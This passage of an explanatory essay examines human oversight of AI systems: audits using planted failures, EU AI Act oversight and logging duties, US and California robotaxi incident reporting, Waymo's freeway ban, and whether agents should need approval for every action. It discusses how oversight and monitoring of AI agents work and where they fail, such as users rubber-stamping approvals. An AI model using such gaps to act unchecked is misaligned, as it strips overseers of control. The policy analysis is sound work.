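The same audit would be a poor way to measure how well users catch defects, because it finds so few of them. Planting failures takes less work, since the deployer knows where they all are. Auditors can lose concentration too, as Uber's paid operator did in Tempe, so their sample should also include some planted failures.

Outside sensors can help when a failure is visible from outside the system. The bus cameras in Austin worked because they ran all the time and belonged to the school district. Cameras would not detect other failures, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

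Independent testers can look for such errors by asking a chatbot questions and comparing its answers with official information. Voters can't easily do this, because someone who asks a chatbot for a deadline doesn't usually know the right one. But a test covers only the questions testers thought to ask, so it is least useful for finding the unexpected failures that emerge in everyday use.

### What the law requires

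The EU AI Act's main duties on human oversight do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents are generally not classed as high-risk, and the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law.

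Where the duties apply, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can detect anomalies. Those people must also be able "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Awareness alone may not help much. In the life-support simulation, most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still missed its first failure.

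*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and surroundings cause automation bias. An employer who gives one person 300 decisions an hour to check may undo whatever safeguards the provider built in.

Deployers will also have duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is enough to investigate a recent incident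 but barely enough to see whether oversight has declined, since the GitHub study of code reviewers needed seven months of records.

The July amendment weakened a separate duty to promote AI literacy, which covers all providers and deployers. They now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or partial automation. They have five days to report a crash if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must include many less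 serious crashes in monthly reports.

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a customer or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. This makes reports harder to ignore, but the rule still depends on the company hearing of the crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version because a vehicle being towed is no longer a reason to report a partial-automation crash.

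The order remains in force into 2028, and in 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. The reports are a primary source of information about possible defects, but they cover only crashes. The order does not require companies to report that a robotaxi has repeatedly passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

California covers some of that gap. Since 1 July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer believes the car put people in danger (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The DMV then investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit (The Washington Times,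 2026).

California's new rules also require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A car can record all of these without anyone paying attention. But a car that misinterprets a situation may drive smoothly through it, and its data would show nothing unusual.

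| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who has to notice the failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU: design systems so that overseers can spot anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Starts December 2027 for Annex III uses | The assigned overseer |
| EU: monitor the system, suspend it if risky, report serious incidents | Starts December 2027 for Annex III uses | The deployer |
| EU: keep automatic logs for at least six months | Starts December 2027 for Annex III uses | Nobody, though someone must read the logs |
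| US: report certain crashes | In force | Anyone who tells the company, or the car's own systems |
| California: forward police notices of traffic violations | In force since July 2026 | A police officer |
| California: report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking | Adopted April 2026, with some rules phased in | Nobody, if the car registers the event |

None of these duties depends on a robotaxi passenger paying attention. California has also shown that a regulator can act quickly on what other people see. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until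 it could show it had fixed the problem. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

Six days is fast, but similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, according to the department's statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). As with the school buses, people outside the cars had revealed a fault, and the first fix did not fully correct it.

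### Whether to require approval of every action

A law could go further and require a person to approve everything an agent does. Anthropic argued in February that such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

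The tester experiment supports the first half of this argument, since a legal requirement to click "approve" would not make anyone read the request. The second half is weaker. Anthropic's usage data do not establish that experienced users monitor well, and the data come mostly from programming, where people can test the results. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The company also sells agents, which would be less attractive under a rule requiring constant approval. Regulators would also find it harder to verify that somebody was in a position to intervene effectively than that somebody approved an action.

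A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API appear irreversible. At that rate, a user who would otherwise get 250 prompts a day would get about two, and would have time to read them. The rule would work only if the system recognised which actions are irreversible and users did not treat the remaining prompts as a formality.

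Removing approvals could also make it harder to hold someone accountable. An approval record names a person who saw the request and allowed it. If a classifier allowed the action while the user was asleep, the company that made the agent, the employer who chose the setting and the programmer who started the task can each blame one of the others. The Gusto engineer believes "you're still responsible for what happens".

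An approval is weak evidence of responsibility if people approve 97% of requests, many perhaps without reading them. The approval may mainly give the company someone to blame. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody reviews the system's output.

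California's notices assign responsibility without relying on a user's approval, because they go to the manufacturer whether or not anyone was in the car. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the scholar Ben Green's proposal for a similar shift for governments. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and the public would have a democratic say in whether to allow it, so the burden would not rest on the individual who checks each output.

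An employer could apply the same idea to coding agents by naming the person who decides which actions need approval, recording each change to those settings, and holding that person responsible for what the audits find. That person would need the authority to switch auto mode off and enough time to read the audit results.
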